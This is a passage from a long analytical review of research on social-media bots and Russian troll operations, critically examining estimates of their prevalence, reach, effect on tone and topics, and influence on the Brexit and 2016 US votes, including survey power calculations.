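Ferrara's figures on the 2016 US presidential campaign first appeared in a paper he wrote with Alessandro Bessi, published just before the vote. The paper estimated that about 400,000 bots had joined the discussion and posted about 3.8 million tweets, 19% of the total, and both estimates spread widely. Bessi and Ferrara tested only the 50,000 most active of nearly 2.8 million accounts, and Botometer flagged 14.4% of them. Applying that rate to all 2.8 million accounts gives 400,000, and treating the tweets the same way gives 3.8 million. The estimates therefore seem to assume that bots were as common among accounts that tweeted once or twice as among the busiest 2%. Rizoiu, Graham and colleagues (2018), in *#DEBATENIGHT*, pointed out that this sampling could make the figure too high, because Botometer uses an account's level of activity to judge whether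 it is a bot.

Bessi and Ferrara also found that people replied to other people much more than to accounts flagged as bots, but retweeted both about equally often. If the detector wrongly flagged many humans, the equal retweet rates are unsurprising, because the comparison was partly between humans and humans. The same errors would have narrowed the gap in replies, so the real gap was probably larger. Ferrara suggests that simple bots could not write anything engaging enough to start a conversation, which is much less true of language-model bots.

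Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017), in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, collected every public tweet between May 2016 and March 2017 that linked to any of 120 sites that fact-checkers and news organisations had listed as regular publishers of false or misleading stories. They found 13.6 million tweets about 389,569 articles. In a random sample of 915 accounts that had shared at least one such link, Botometer flagged 6%, but those accounts had posted 31% of the tweets. Since 6% of 915 is about 55 accounts, a few very active ones could have greatly changed the 31% figure. Among the 961 accounts that shared the most links, Botometer flagged 33%.

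Shao and colleagues argue that the bots did more than add to the volume of tweets. Among the 1,000 most viral articles, they found that bots were especially common in the first few seconds after an article appeared on Twitter. The most bot-like accounts also tended to mention users with large followings, presumably to get retweeted. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets that all linked to the same false claim about illegal votes. People retweeted links from bots as readily as links from other people. Articles that bots tweeted more also got more tweets from humans, and the human total grew faster than the bot total.

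Much of this would look the same if the bots had little influence. Some of the early accounts may have been automatic feeds that tweet every article as soon as a site publishes it. All 1,000 articles spread widely, so the timing does not show whether bots shared less successful articles less at the start. A sensational headline attracts both bots and people, which would make the two totals rise together. Shao and colleagues did not find the same pattern for articles from fact-checking sites, which suggests that the low-credibility articles differed in some way, but the difference could have been their headlines.

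They also simulated removing accounts from the retweet network, starting with the most bot-like, and counted how many articles were left. Most of the low-credibility articles disappeared, though removing the most influential accounts, which were mostly human, eliminated more of them. The simulation assumes that if a bot had not posted a link, nobody else would have. It also counts articles equally, so a story that one bot posted and another retweeted counts as much as a story that thousands of people shared. The simulation is good evidence that bots kept many obscure articles in circulation, but weaker evidence of their effect on popular ones.

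### Influence scores and the Catalan referendum

Rizoiu and colleagues tried to measure each account's influence directly. They collected 6.5 million tweets by 1.5 million users from the two hours around the first Trump–Clinton debate, on 26 September 2016, and ran the detector over all the users instead of only the busiest. Influence was hard to trace because Twitter credits every retweet to the original author. If Ann posts something, Bob retweets it and Carol finds it through Bob, the record shows only that Bob and Carol both retweeted Ann.

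They therefore estimated the missing links. For each retweet, their model estimates the probability that it came through each earlier account in the chain, favouring accounts that have more followers and posted more recently. If Carol retweets a post that Ann, with 1,000 followers, and Bob, with 3,000, shared almost simultaneously, the model gives a 75% chance that she got it from Bob. An account's influence score reflects how many later retweets probably passed through it, directly or indirectly. On this measure, the average bot was 2.5 times as influential as the average human, and pro-Republican bots were twice as influential as pro-Democrat ones.

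The score depends heavily on follower counts, which operators can inflate by buying fake followers. A bot with 50,000 fake followers would get credit for retweets by people who had never seen its posts. Rizoiu and colleagues caution that detectors often flag accounts run by teams of people, such as those of organisations, as bots. A few large organisations misclassified this way would raise the bots' average score considerably. The researchers also found that most pro-Republican users had middling influence and were probably human, and they warn against saying that bots dominated political Twitter.

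*Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems* (Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico, 2018) examines about 3.6 million tweets from the twelve days around the Catalan independence referendum of 1 October 2017. Its detector classified nearly one in three users as a bot, and these accounts produced 23.6% of the posts and 38.8% of the replies. About 19% of all interactions went from a bot to a human, and three-quarters of those were bots retweeting something a person had written.

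The bots mostly stayed at the edge of the network. Stella and colleagues ranked accounts in its core by PageRank, which scores an account highly if other high-scoring accounts interact with it. Humans there were 1.8 times as central as bots on average. But the bots directed their activity at the best-connected people, and Stella and colleagues conclude that this made the bots influential. They also found hostile associations that came only from bots, such as hashtags linked to a Catalan phrase meaning "they are beasts".

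The evidence does not fully support the word "exposure" in the title, because the records show that bots retweeted and mentioned people but not who saw the results. When a bot retweets a famous politician, the politician may get a notification among thousands of others, and any followers the bot has may see the tweet. The bots' retweets were also negative among supporters of independence and positive among opponents, just as people's retweets were. That fits the finding that bots mainly passed on human posts, and it means anyone following the discussion would have seen much the same mood without them.

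### Studies that gave bots a small role

Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral published *The Spread of True and False News Online* in *Science* in 2018. They collected stories that six fact-checking organisations had judged true or false and traced how each spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. Their data included about 126,000 chains of retweets involving some 3 million people. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. When the researchers used a detector to remove bots from the data, false news still spread further and faster than true news. Bots had sped up true and false stories by about the same amount.

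The study tested whether bots explain the gap between the spread of false and true news, though many people took the result to mean that bots don't matter. Say a false story gets 1,200 retweets and a true one gets 600, and bots account for a sixth of each. Without the bots' retweets, the totals are 1,000 and 500, so the false story still spreads twice as far. Bots explain none of that ratio, but they produced 300 retweets. The totals without bots also still include any human retweets that the bots prompted.

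Shao and colleagues give two reasons why their results only appear to conflict with those of Vosoughi and colleagues. Vosoughi and colleagues studied only fact-checked stories, whereas most articles on unreliable sites are never fact-checked. Their analysis also missed cases where bots amplify an article by posting a link that a human had already posted. Both points are fair, and a third difference is that Shao and colleagues mainly report the share of activity that came from bots, while Vosoughi and colleagues compare two kinds of news.

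Manlio De Domenico, who co-wrote the earlier study of the Catalan referendum, returned to it with Sandra González-Bailón in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events* (2021), which also covers the yellow vest protests in France. They compared bots with unverified human accounts and with verified accounts, which at that time belonged mostly to journalists, politicians, news organisations and celebrities whose identity Twitter had checked. Verified accounts were far more visible than bots, but bots attracted more attention than unverified human accounts. The title mentions only the first result, though a title about the second would have been just as accurate and more alarming.

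Nobody could repeat that comparison on X today, because since 2023 the platform has sold verification to anyone who pays.

Adam Dunn and colleagues came closest to measuring exposure in *Limited Role of Bots in Spreading Vaccine-Critical Information* (2020). They chose 53,188 active American users and identified the vaccine tweets that accounts followed by those users posted or retweeted over nearly three years, between 2017 and 2019. The typical user could have seen 757 of these tweets, of which 27 were critical of vaccines and none came from a bot.

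Gallwitz and Kreil later sampled this study's list of flagged accounts and found that it consisted almost entirely of humans. These errors strengthen the study's conclusion, because the typical user followed nobody who shared a flagged account's vaccine tweets, even with thousands of humans wrongly on the list. Any bots that the detector missed would weaken the conclusion. A small minority of users could still have seen a great many bot posts, and an operator may care most about that minority. Users also see posts from accounts they don't follow, because a platform's ranking software recommends posts by strangers.

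### How all of these findings can be true

The two groups of studies disagree less about facts than about what to count. A single invented example can reproduce most of their results. In it, 10,000 accounts share links about some issue and, as Shao and colleagues found, 6% of the accounts post 31% of the tweets. A "delivery" means one tweet reaching one human follower's feed.

| | Bots | Ordinary users | Verified accounts |
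|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 600 | 9,390 | 10 |
| Tweets | 31,000 | 68,000 | 1,000 |
| Human followers per account | 50 | 200 | 100,000 |
| Deliveries | 1.55 million | 13.6 million | 100 million |
| Share of all tweets | 31% | 68% | 1% |
| Share of all deliveries | 1.3% | 11.8% | 86.8% |
| Deliveries per account | about 2,600 | about 1,400 | 10 million |

How large a role bots appear to play depends on the measure. Bots posted nearly a third of the tweets in the discussion. The average bot reached almost twice as many feeds as the average ordinary user because it posted so much more. But bots look negligible compared with verified accounts, and only about one in 75 tweets that arrived in people's feeds came from a bot.

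The figure of 50 human followers per bot is a guess, and the estimate of bots' share of deliveries depends on it. If bots had 1,000 human followers each, they would account for about 21% of deliveries. *Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump* describes a discussion in which a small number of bots produced a disproportionate share of the tweets and together had a very large following. Some of those followers could be fake, but the finding is a reason not to assume that bots never reach people.

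The same distinction matters for the most common overall figure, Ng and Carley's estimate that bots produce about a fifth of the talk about global events. *When Nobody Around Is Real* (Yu, Wu and Lan, 2026) repeats it as roughly 20% of conversations. The figure is the seven-event average described earlier, which was a share of users, not of posts. The bots' share of posts would be higher than 20% if they posted much more than other users, as in the study by Shao and colleagues, and lower if many of them were fake followers that rarely posted. *(Re)shaping online narratives*, another study of the first Trump impeachment, counted tweets and attributed at least 22 to 24% of them to bots. None of these percentages shows who read the posts.

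The number of bot tweets delivered to users is much more relevant to whether bots could have changed minds than the number posted. Studies that counted something close to deliveries found that bots played a small role. These studies covered ordinary users in a few countries before 2020, but did not measure any indirect influence bots may have had through ranking software or journalists.

### View counts that bots produce

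X now shows a view count under each post, which measures exposure much more closely than counts of tweets or followers do. But in the autumn of 2026, operators of Russian bots made view counts nearly useless for the posts that researchers most wanted to measure.

The fake celebrity videos about the US midterms typically showed tens or hundreds of thousands of views. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a clip could reach 200,000 views in its first hour and then gain no more, and that the posts drew almost no likes or reposts. A video that people are really watching gains views for days as they share it, and some viewers react. A view count that jumps and then stops suggests that somebody bought a fixed number of views.

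A reader who sees only the total can't separate the bought views from the real ones. Likes can give a rough estimate of the real audience when they are genuine. If a clip shows 200,000 views and 40 likes, and comparable genuine videos get one like per 100 views, then perhaps 4,000 people watched it. But operators sometimes buy likes too. DFRLab's *Investigation* (2024), from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, described fake videos about election fraud that had fewer than 7,000 views each. One post had 291 likes but no replies or reposts, and others had more than 100 likes and reposts, nearly all from a bot network that also promoted cryptocurrency. In 2024 the likes were suspicious and the views were modest, the reverse of the pattern in 2026, so a correction that works for one campaign may fail for the next.

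Fake engagement is also cheap. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga that studies online manipulation, regularly tests this. In one experiment across seven platforms, more than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 units of engagement, such as likes, views and comments. The platforms removed just over half of the accounts the researchers identified, the platforms' best result so far.

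When campaigns are compared by view count, those whose operators bought the most views will appear the most dangerous, even if nobody is watching. Journalists who report the totals then give the videos a real audience. An operator may also buy views simply to show a large number to whoever is paying for the campaign.

The same uncertainty applies to apparently successful posts. On 20 October 2026, fake videos making a baseless accusation against James Talarico, a Democratic politician in Texas, appeared on X, and one post passed 1.3 million views. Researchers from Graphika, Clemson University and the security company Alethea attributed the videos to Storm-1516. Most of those views could be genuine, since Storm-1516 often works through influencers with real followers, but no one can tell from the count alone.

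A bot network's total views can make its audience look larger than it was, even if every view is real. The Insider reported on a network on X whose 123,000 replies got 4.7 million views in total. That is an average of about 38 views per reply, and the same people may have seen many of the replies.

Outsiders see only the total number of views. X could measure bots' reach much better, because its logs show which accounts viewed the posts, whether those accounts behaved like people, and how long they watched.

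### Whether the tone changed

Reach is necessary for an effect but does not guarantee one. Some researchers have looked for effects by using records of posts to check whether people began to write differently after encountering a bot.

Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres (2024), in *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, studied tweets about Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest movement, from November and December 2019. They first examined the timing of tweets in four sudden surges of discussion. In all four, the number of tweets from bots helped to predict the number from humans about half an hour later. In three, human tweets also helped to predict bot tweets. This method, called a Granger test, shows only that one series of numbers improves forecasts of another. Bots that react to news quickly will "predict" people who react to it slowly, even if they have no influence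 on them. Ferrara's timeline of MacronLeaks has the same problem.

Their second analysis is more informative. They found 303 people who had replied to a bot, and 184 similar users who had taken part in the same discussion without directly interacting with one. They compared each person's tweets from the 30 days before and the 30 days after, then subtracted the second group's change from the first group's, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1 fell from 0.10 to 0.02 among those who had replied to bots, and from 0.09 to 0.07 among the others. The falls are 0.08 and 0.02, so the estimated effect is a fall of 0.06. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced everybody, such as bad news about the climate.

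Li and colleagues found that people's tweets became more negative after they interacted with any type of bot. People tweeted more after interacting with political bots that imitated grassroots supporters, and less after interacting with other bots. Tone changed most among people who had been neutral about the protests, and the study found no effect among opponents of the movement.

The study's main weakness is that people in the first group chose to reply. Someone who is already getting angry about a subject is more likely both to start arguing with a stranger and to write angry tweets in the following weeks. Subtraction cannot remove the effect of anger that starts rising just as the person replies to a bot. People who replied to a human would have been a better comparison group, because they would show whether an exchange with a bot is any worse than an ordinary argument on Twitter.

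The bot detection also raises doubts. Li and colleagues classified 48% of the accounts in their data as bots, a very high share for a discussion among climate activists and their critics. They got broadly similar results with stricter thresholds, but if many of the flagged accounts were very active humans, the study partly measured the effect of arguing with them. The comparison group must also have read many tweets from flagged accounts without replying to them.

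In some records, bots are less toxic than humans. *Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump* found that bots generally used less toxic language than humans in that discussion, although they shared lower-quality news. A bot that mostly posts headlines will seem polite beside people who are arguing, even if its posts started the argument. Finding out whether they did requires a different measurement.

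### Eleven invented stories

Changes in what people talk about are easier to trace than changes in tone, at least when the new subject is unusual. Communication researchers use "agenda-building" to mean the process by which politicians, the press and others try to influence which subjects get attention. Phillip Arceneaux, Josh Anderson and colleagues studied bots' role in agenda-building during Ohio's 2022 midterm campaign in a paper for the *Journal of Public Relations Research*. Arceneaux and Anderson discussed the work in October 2026 on "Bots, Algorithms, and Political Narratives", an episode of the statistics podcast *Stats + Stories*.

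It is difficult to study whether bots influence the conversation during an ordinary campaign. If bots tweet about inflation on Monday and a candidate brings it up on Tuesday, the candidate may have been following the bots, but new price figures on Monday morning could have prompted both. Inflation would also have come up at some point without the bots.

The Clemson University study of Storm-1516, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, largely avoids this problem. Linvill and Warren call the operation's three-step method narrative laundering. The operators invent a story and post it online. They then pay or otherwise use influencers to spread it among people likely to believe it. If this works, people unconnected to the operation repeat the story as ordinary news. According to Clemson University's *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian ‘narrative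 laundering’*, the Cartier story, with the added claim that Zelenskyy's wife had got a sales employee fired, appeared on the website of *The Nation*, a Nigerian newspaper, so readers who looked for the source would have found a real news outlet.

The study traced each story by an unusual word, such as "Cartier". In the interview that Jackson and Hendrix published, Warren explained that the team needed only two counts, which commercial monitoring tools still supply: how many posts mentioned Zelenskyy, and how many mentioned both Zelenskyy and a word such as "yacht". They did not need the text of millions of posts, which X no longer provides cheaply. Dividing the second count by the first gives the word's share of the conversation. The share for "yacht" was practically zero for several weeks before the yacht story appeared, and it rose after the operation released the story. The researchers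 also read a large sample of complete posts to check that the words meant what they seemed to mean.

The average of about 8% in the week after release is large for a planted story. If X users wrote 250,000 posts about Zelenskyy in a week, 20,000 of them would be about a purchase that never happened. This result didn't require a bot detector, so detection errors cannot have distorted it.

Some features of the design probably make the operation look more successful than it usually is. Linvill described the eleven stories as very well documented, and stories that spread are more likely to become well documented. Including invented stories that disappeared without trace would lower the average. A simple count also includes posts that mock or debunk the Cartier story, because they contain the same two words as posts that endorse it. In some weeks, much of the 8% could have come from Ukraine's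 defenders. That would still be a success for an operation that wanted people to discuss Zelenskyy's spending, though a smaller one than if everyone posting had believed the story.

Paid influencers did more than bots to spread these stories, so the 8% does not measure what bots can do. *Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) had already reported that the campaign, unlike Russia's operations of 2015 to 2017, did not rely mainly on fake social media personas. Influencers bring audiences that already trust them. The Matryoshka campaign instead uses large numbers of fake profiles to post identical material under the logos of real news organisations. In 2026 its posts got almost no likes or reposts.

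The contrast doesn't prove that bots are useless, because the two operations spread different stories to different audiences, and bots might help make an influencer's post look popular. A study could test whether bots work on their own by applying the same method to stories that only bots had spread. It would need a distinctive word for each story and a way to exclude the bots' own posts from the count, since an operator with enough accounts could raise the word's share even if no one else used it.

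### What posts reveal about belief

All of this evidence concerns what accounts did. Someone may retweet the Cartier story because she believes it, because she finds it funny, or because she wants her friends to see the nonsense that is circulating. Most people who read a post leave no public trace, so the record could include five people who retweeted a story they would have believed anyway and omit a hundred who quietly changed their minds about Zelenskyy.

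Researchers usually infer opinions from posts by having software score the words as positive or negative, but these scores can mislead. On the day of Catalonia's independence referendum, supporters of independence wrote negative tweets because police had used violence against voters. Those tweets expressed anger at the Spanish government, and probably a stronger commitment to the cause. Their negative scores do not mean that supporters had lost faith in independence, or that bots had made them unhappy.

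Li and colleagues tried to separate tone from opinion by having ChatGPT classify each person's tweets as for, neutral or against the protests. People's tone worsened after contact with bots, but their support for the protests did not change detectably. About 7% of those who replied to bots switched sides completely, compared with 6% of the others. But the two groups had only 303 and 184 people, so the study would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 6 percentage points. It also measured only the opinions that people chose to tweet.

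Even a large, well-measured audience may include few people whose minds could change. The study of the first Trump impeachment found that bots promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory had less impact per account than other bots, probably because many of their followers already agreed with them. In the platform's records, a view by someone who already believes the message looks the same as a view by an undecided voter. To tell these viewers apart, researchers have to ask people what they think, preferably before and after they see the posts.

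## Whether bots and trolls changed attitudes and votes

The best-known estimate of how many votes bots moved was derived from tweets, without asking any voters. In *Social Media, Sentiment and Public Opinions*, Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera (2018) calculated that bots had added 1.76 percentage points to the Leave share of the Brexit vote and reduced Trump's share of the 2016 US vote by 3.23 points. Many people misquote the second figure as a boost to Trump.

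These are very large effects. Researchers who did survey voters, and who knew what was in their Twitter feeds, found no such effects. The disagreement comes partly from weak steps in the economists' calculation and partly from the limits of what a survey can detect.

### From a bot's tweet to a person's tweet

Gorodnichenko and his co-authors collected tweets about Brexit and the US election and kept those that took a side, about 2.7 million on Brexit and 7.2 million on the election. They used keywords to decide which side a tweet supported. One of the pro-Leave keywords was "leave", so a tweet warning that prices would rise if Britain decided to leave would have counted as support for leaving.

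The researchers identified bots with their own rules. In the Brexit data, they flagged an account on any day when it tweeted at least ten times, tweeted at least five times between midnight and 6 a.m., or posted the same text three times. They counted an account as a bot if they flagged it on most of its days in the data. They report that these rules agreed with Botometer on 90% of accounts, but this is weak support because the rules identified so few bots, only 850 among some 588,000 accounts according to the journal version of the paper, *Social media, sentiment and public opinions* (2021). If Botometer flagged a tenth of the accounts, a rule that called every account human would also have agreed with it 90% of the time.

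The journal version has a better check, which uses the matches England and Wales played in the European football championship on 11 June 2016. During the matches, people tweeted much less about Brexit, while the accounts classified as bots kept tweeting as before.

Gorodnichenko and colleagues also estimated how people responded to bots. They divided each campaign into ten-minute intervals and counted the tweets from bots and humans on each side. They then measured how much human tweeting rose when bot tweeting rose, allowing for the time of day, the day of the campaign and everything tweeted in the previous four hours. One extra pro-Leave tweet from a bot was associated with about two extra pro-Leave tweets from humans. For Remain, the figure was about 0.7. Bots had almost no effect on the other side's supporters, and the response faded within a few hours.

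All of this depends on the model's assumption that people can react to bots within the same ten minutes, but bots cannot react to people. If both are reacting to the same news, as they may have been with MacronLeaks, the model will count the people's tweets as a response to the bots. Gorodnichenko and colleagues tested for this in 2021 by adding a count of news stories from 50 American and six British outlets, and their estimates barely changed. This is a useful check on published news, but it does not cover a live debate or a tweet that suddenly becomes popular.

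The economists' figures suggest that bots reacted to people almost as quickly as other humans did, once the small number of bots is taken into account, although the economists concluded that bots hardly respond to humans. In the ten minutes after a human posted a popular tweet about Brexit, other humans retweeted it about four times on average, and bots 0.2 times. Bots therefore made about 5% of these quick retweets, but they posted only about 8% of all the tweets in the Brexit data.

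### From tweets to votes

Gorodnichenko and colleagues estimated the effect of bots by removing the unexpected part of the bot traffic from their model and recalculating how much people would have tweeted. On the day before the referendum, 62.76% of human tweets that took a side were pro-Leave. Without that bot traffic, the share would have been 60.69%, according to the model.

They then needed to convert tweets into votes. They compared regions and found that where the pro-Leave share of tweets was one point higher, the Leave vote was 0.85 points higher. Multiplying the two numbers gives the result:

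(62.76 − 60.69) × 0.85 = 1.76 percentage points.

They did the same for the US election using differences between states. The 2021 version repeats both calculations with revised data.

| | Leave, 2018 version | Leave, 2021 version | Trump, 2018 version | Trump, 2021 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human tweets | 62.76% | 62.76% | 48.42% | 48.09% |
| Share without bots (model) | 60.69% | 60.69% | 53.89% | 54.13% |
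| Votes per point of tweets | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Effect of bots on the vote | +1.76 | +1.12 | −3.23 | −3.62 |

The conversion from tweets to votes is the weakest step. Regions with many Leave supporters produce many Leave tweets and many Leave votes because the same people do both, but extra tweets don't necessarily produce extra votes. Suppose a town has 60 Leave voters and 40 Remain voters, who each tweet once, and bots then provoke 20 of the Leave voters into tweeting again. Leave's share of the tweets rises from 60% to 67%, and nearly six points of the vote would be attributed to the bots under this method, although the town still votes 60 to 40.

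This explanation is quite likely, given the first half of the paper. If bots mainly stirred up people who already agreed with them, most of the extra tweets came from people who would have voted the same way anyway.

The calculation also uses only the day before the election, by which time many Americans had already voted. Pro-Clinton tweeting surged in the last days of the campaign, which is why bots appear to have helped her. Using a day in mid-October might have produced a different result.

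Even if every step were sound, removing the bots would not have changed either result. Leave won 51.9% of the vote, and subtracting 1.76 points leaves 50.1%. That is still a majority, although Gorodnichenko and colleagues wrote that the difference could have been large enough to influence the outcome. Trump would have won by more without the bots.

### What changed in the journal version

According to the 2018 abstract, bots "have a tangible effect" on people's tweeting and could contribute to the vote outcomes. In a summary for VoxEU, a site where economists present their research, the same authors called the effect on the votes "likely marginal but possibly large enough" to matter. In the 2021 abstract, they wrote only that bots "could have a tangible effect" on tweeting, and they ended with political polarization instead of votes. They also state that they cannot establish causes with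 data of this kind.

However, they kept the vote calculation and moved it to an online appendix, with a warning that the link between tweets and votes is a correlation and does not measure persuasion.

The appendix also shows that the Brexit figure is very uncertain. The slope in the new chart is 0.51 (the calculation uses 0.54), with a standard error of 0.50. The true slope could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 1.5, so the effect on the Leave vote could be anything from minus one point to plus three. In the 2018 chart, the slope was 0.85, with a standard error of 0.04. Some of the vote shares in that chart were probably wrong, because its scale for the Leave vote started at 50% even though it included London, Scotland and Northern Ireland, which all voted Remain.

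Gorodnichenko and colleagues also tested whether bots change minds. They looked for very active users who tweeted for one side, retweeted a bot from the other side, and then tweeted for that other side. About 10% of 5,325 users in the Brexit data and about 6% of 14,124 in the US data did this at least once. The researchers call these shares small, but the figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many users "switched" after retweeting a human. Sorting tweets by keyword will also have wrongly counted some users as switching.

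### Asking people whose feeds contained the posts

The most informative surveys concern the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg with close links to the Russian government. Its staff, mostly trolls in the sense used here, posed as Americans on social media before and after the 2016 election. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (Almond, Du and Vogel, 2022) describes employees working 12-hour shifts, with more than eighty people assigned to the American operation by July 2016.

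Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, followed 1,496 American Twitter users through the 2016 election. The polling company YouGov interviewed them in three waves between April and October, and asked them after the election how they had voted. The respondents gave the researchers permission to study their Twitter accounts. The researchers collected all 1.2 billion posts made over eight months by the accounts the respondents followed, and searched them for material from accounts that Twitter had identified as the agency's.

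An estimated 63% of American Twitter users, or about 32 million people, could have seen at least one of the agency's posts. But 1% of the respondents, or 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four of the agency's posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The typical respondent's feed contained none in any given week of that month.

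The posts also went mainly to people who needed no persuading. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. Few respondents followed the agency's accounts. Most of the posts reached them through retweets by ordinary users they followed.

Eady and colleagues compared each person's answers before the campaign and at its end on eight issues, such as the wall on the Mexican border, and on how far apart the candidates seemed. People with more of the agency's posts in their feeds did not move towards Trump's positions, come to see the candidates as further apart, or shift towards voting for him. The central estimate is that the posts changed Trump's vote among the respondents by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

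The study's design could have hidden an effect. People who already preferred Trump in April could only switch away from him later, and those with the most exposure mostly already preferred him. This alone would tend to make exposure appear to hurt Trump. The researchers therefore also ran an analysis that accounted for each person's starting preference, and the results were much the same.

A harder problem is that nobody knows which posts the respondents read. The accounts followed by the average respondent produced more than 3,000 posts a day, so respondents probably never saw most of the posts counted as exposures. Counting unseen posts makes any real effect look smaller, just as misclassifying bots does.

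### A smaller study, a year later

*Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) used two surveys of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats from October and November 2017. Twitter had given the researchers confidential data that identified the agency's accounts, so they could see who had followed, liked or retweeted one, or come into contact with one through a friend.

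They measured six outcomes. Four came from the surveys, including how warmly people felt about the other party and whether they would be unhappy if a relative married one of its members. The other two were how many political accounts people followed on Twitter and how many of those were on their own side. Contact with the agency's accounts had no significant effect on any of the six.

This finding is narrower than it sounds, because the main comparison was between 1,106 people with no contact and just 44 who first had contact during the month between the surveys. With groups of that size, the smallest effect the study would probably detect is about 0.43 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how much people differ from each other). Eady and his co-authors cite a large field experiment in which targeted television advertisements about political issues moved opinions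 by about 0.01 standard deviations, and the main comparison could have missed an effect forty times that size.

Bail and colleagues recognised the problem and extended the period to cover February 2016 to April 2018, which raised the number of people with contact to 213. They again found no effect, even among the 67 people who had three or more contacts. But the only suitable question for the whole period asked people to place themselves on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative, and few people change their answer because of some tweets. Even this larger comparison would probably miss effects smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations.

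The study is more useful on who comes into contact with trolls. The strongest predictor of contact was following mostly political accounts from one's own party, and the second strongest was interest in politics. Among people who had contact, interactions with the agency's accounts made up an average of 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets. The study did not cover voting and took place after Twitter had suspended many of the agency's accounts.

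### What a null result excludes

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether seeing bots makes people more likely to vote for a candidate who has about half the vote. She interviews 750 people who saw bots and 750 who did not, once each. By chance alone, the two groups will differ by a few points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference *d* at the usual standard of significance, she needs about

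*n* = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people in each group. With 750 in each, *d* is about 7 percentage points. To detect a difference of one point, she needs about 39,000 in each.

Interviewing the same people twice makes an effect much easier to detect, because most voters don't change their minds during a campaign. If about 5% of people switch between the two candidates for ordinary reasons, looking only at changes leaves much less random variation. With 750 people in each group, the researcher could then detect an effect of about 3 points.

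| Effect to detect | People per group, interviewed once | People per group, interviewed twice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,800 | 2,000 |
| 1 point | 39,000 | 7,800 |
| 0.5 points | 157,000 | 31,000 |
| 0.1 points | 3.9 million | 785,000 |

A survey needs four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. No survey could detect an effect of a tenth of a point on the people exposed, but an effect that small could decide a very close election if enough people were exposed.

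Eady and colleagues report a narrower interval than this table might suggest because they estimate how much the posts changed the vote of the whole sample, including everyone who saw few or none. They do not compare people who saw the posts with people who did not. The top of the interval, 0.78 points, would mean that the posts moved a net 0.78% of Twitter users from Clinton to Trump, which would change the margin among Twitter users by 1.56 points. Only about 21% of American adults used Twitter, so the margin in the whole electorate would change by about 0.33 points, assuming that Twitter users voted at the same rate as everyone else.

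Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, and Clinton would have needed Wisconsin as well as Michigan and Pennsylvania to win the election. So the study is fairly strong evidence that the agency's tweets did not decide the election by persuading the people who received them. It provides little evidence about the few who received the most. If the whole 0.78 points came from the tenth of respondents with 98% of the exposures, nearly 8% of that group could have switched. This is unlikely, since so many of them were already strong Republicans.

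For opinions on issues, the study can exclude most effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations. If shifts in people's answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, 0.2 standard deviations is 6 points. A shift of that size would be valuable to a political campaign, so the study could still have missed effects that matter.

Both surveys would also miss effects that reach everybody. Almond and his co-authors mention the account @TEN_GOP, which appeared to belong to Tennessee Republicans but was probably run by Russian trolls. Two of Trump's sons and his campaign manager, Kellyanne Conway, shared its posts. If a television programme had repeated one of its claims, viewers with no Russian posts in their feeds would have heard it too. Comparing people with and without the posts in their feeds would show no difference, even if the claim had changed minds in both groups.

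### When the trolls took a day off

Almond and colleagues tried to capture these wider effects by using Russian public holidays. The agency's English-language tweeting fell by about 35% on days such as Victory Day (9 May), which mean nothing to most American voters. If something in American politics also changed on those days, the drop in tweeting could be the reason. This method avoids the confounding that affects most studies of bots, because the dates of Russian holidays don't depend on American news.

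One study looked at betting markets on the 2016 election. Across 15 holidays between November 2014 and November 2016, the implied chance of a Republican victory was about one percentage point lower on the holiday than on the surrounding days, and the Democrats' chance was about one point higher. The study suggests that if a one-third drop in trolling on holidays lowers the Republicans' chance by one point, stopping trolling altogether might lower it by three.

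There are good reasons to doubt that this reflects votes. Betting odds record what gamblers expect, and a quiet day on Twitter may influence a gambler who reads it even if it influences no voter. One day with fewer troll posts seems unlikely to noticeably change an election that was, for most of these holidays, many months away. There were also only 15 holidays, and at least two fell on days when American parties were choosing their candidates, which moves the odds by itself. Nevada Republicans held their caucuses on 23 February 2016, and Michigan and other states voted on 8 March.

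On the same holidays, the researchers found no change in share prices or in a daily index of how happy English-language tweets were. They also found no effect on the odds for the 2020 election, though they had only eight holidays to study, all years before the vote. Their study is a reason not to treat the survey results as conclusive, but it is much weaker evidence than a measured change in how people voted would be.

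### From trolls to bots

The Internet Research Agency paid people to pose as Americans, and its most successful accounts built up real followings. A slogan retweeted by a simple bot is unlikely to be more persuasive than a post written by one of these trolls. If the trolls changed few votes, that is some evidence that the simple bots of 2016 changed few votes too.

Exposure to bots is probably also concentrated among a few users, as it was for Russian trolls. Posts from both mostly reach people through other users who choose to share them, and those users tend to have followers who agree with them. Eady and colleagues found that 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of exposures to the Russian posts, but at most 37% of exposures to posts from American politicians. An account at the edge of the network is likely to reach a few enthusiasts repeatedly and rarely reach anyone else.

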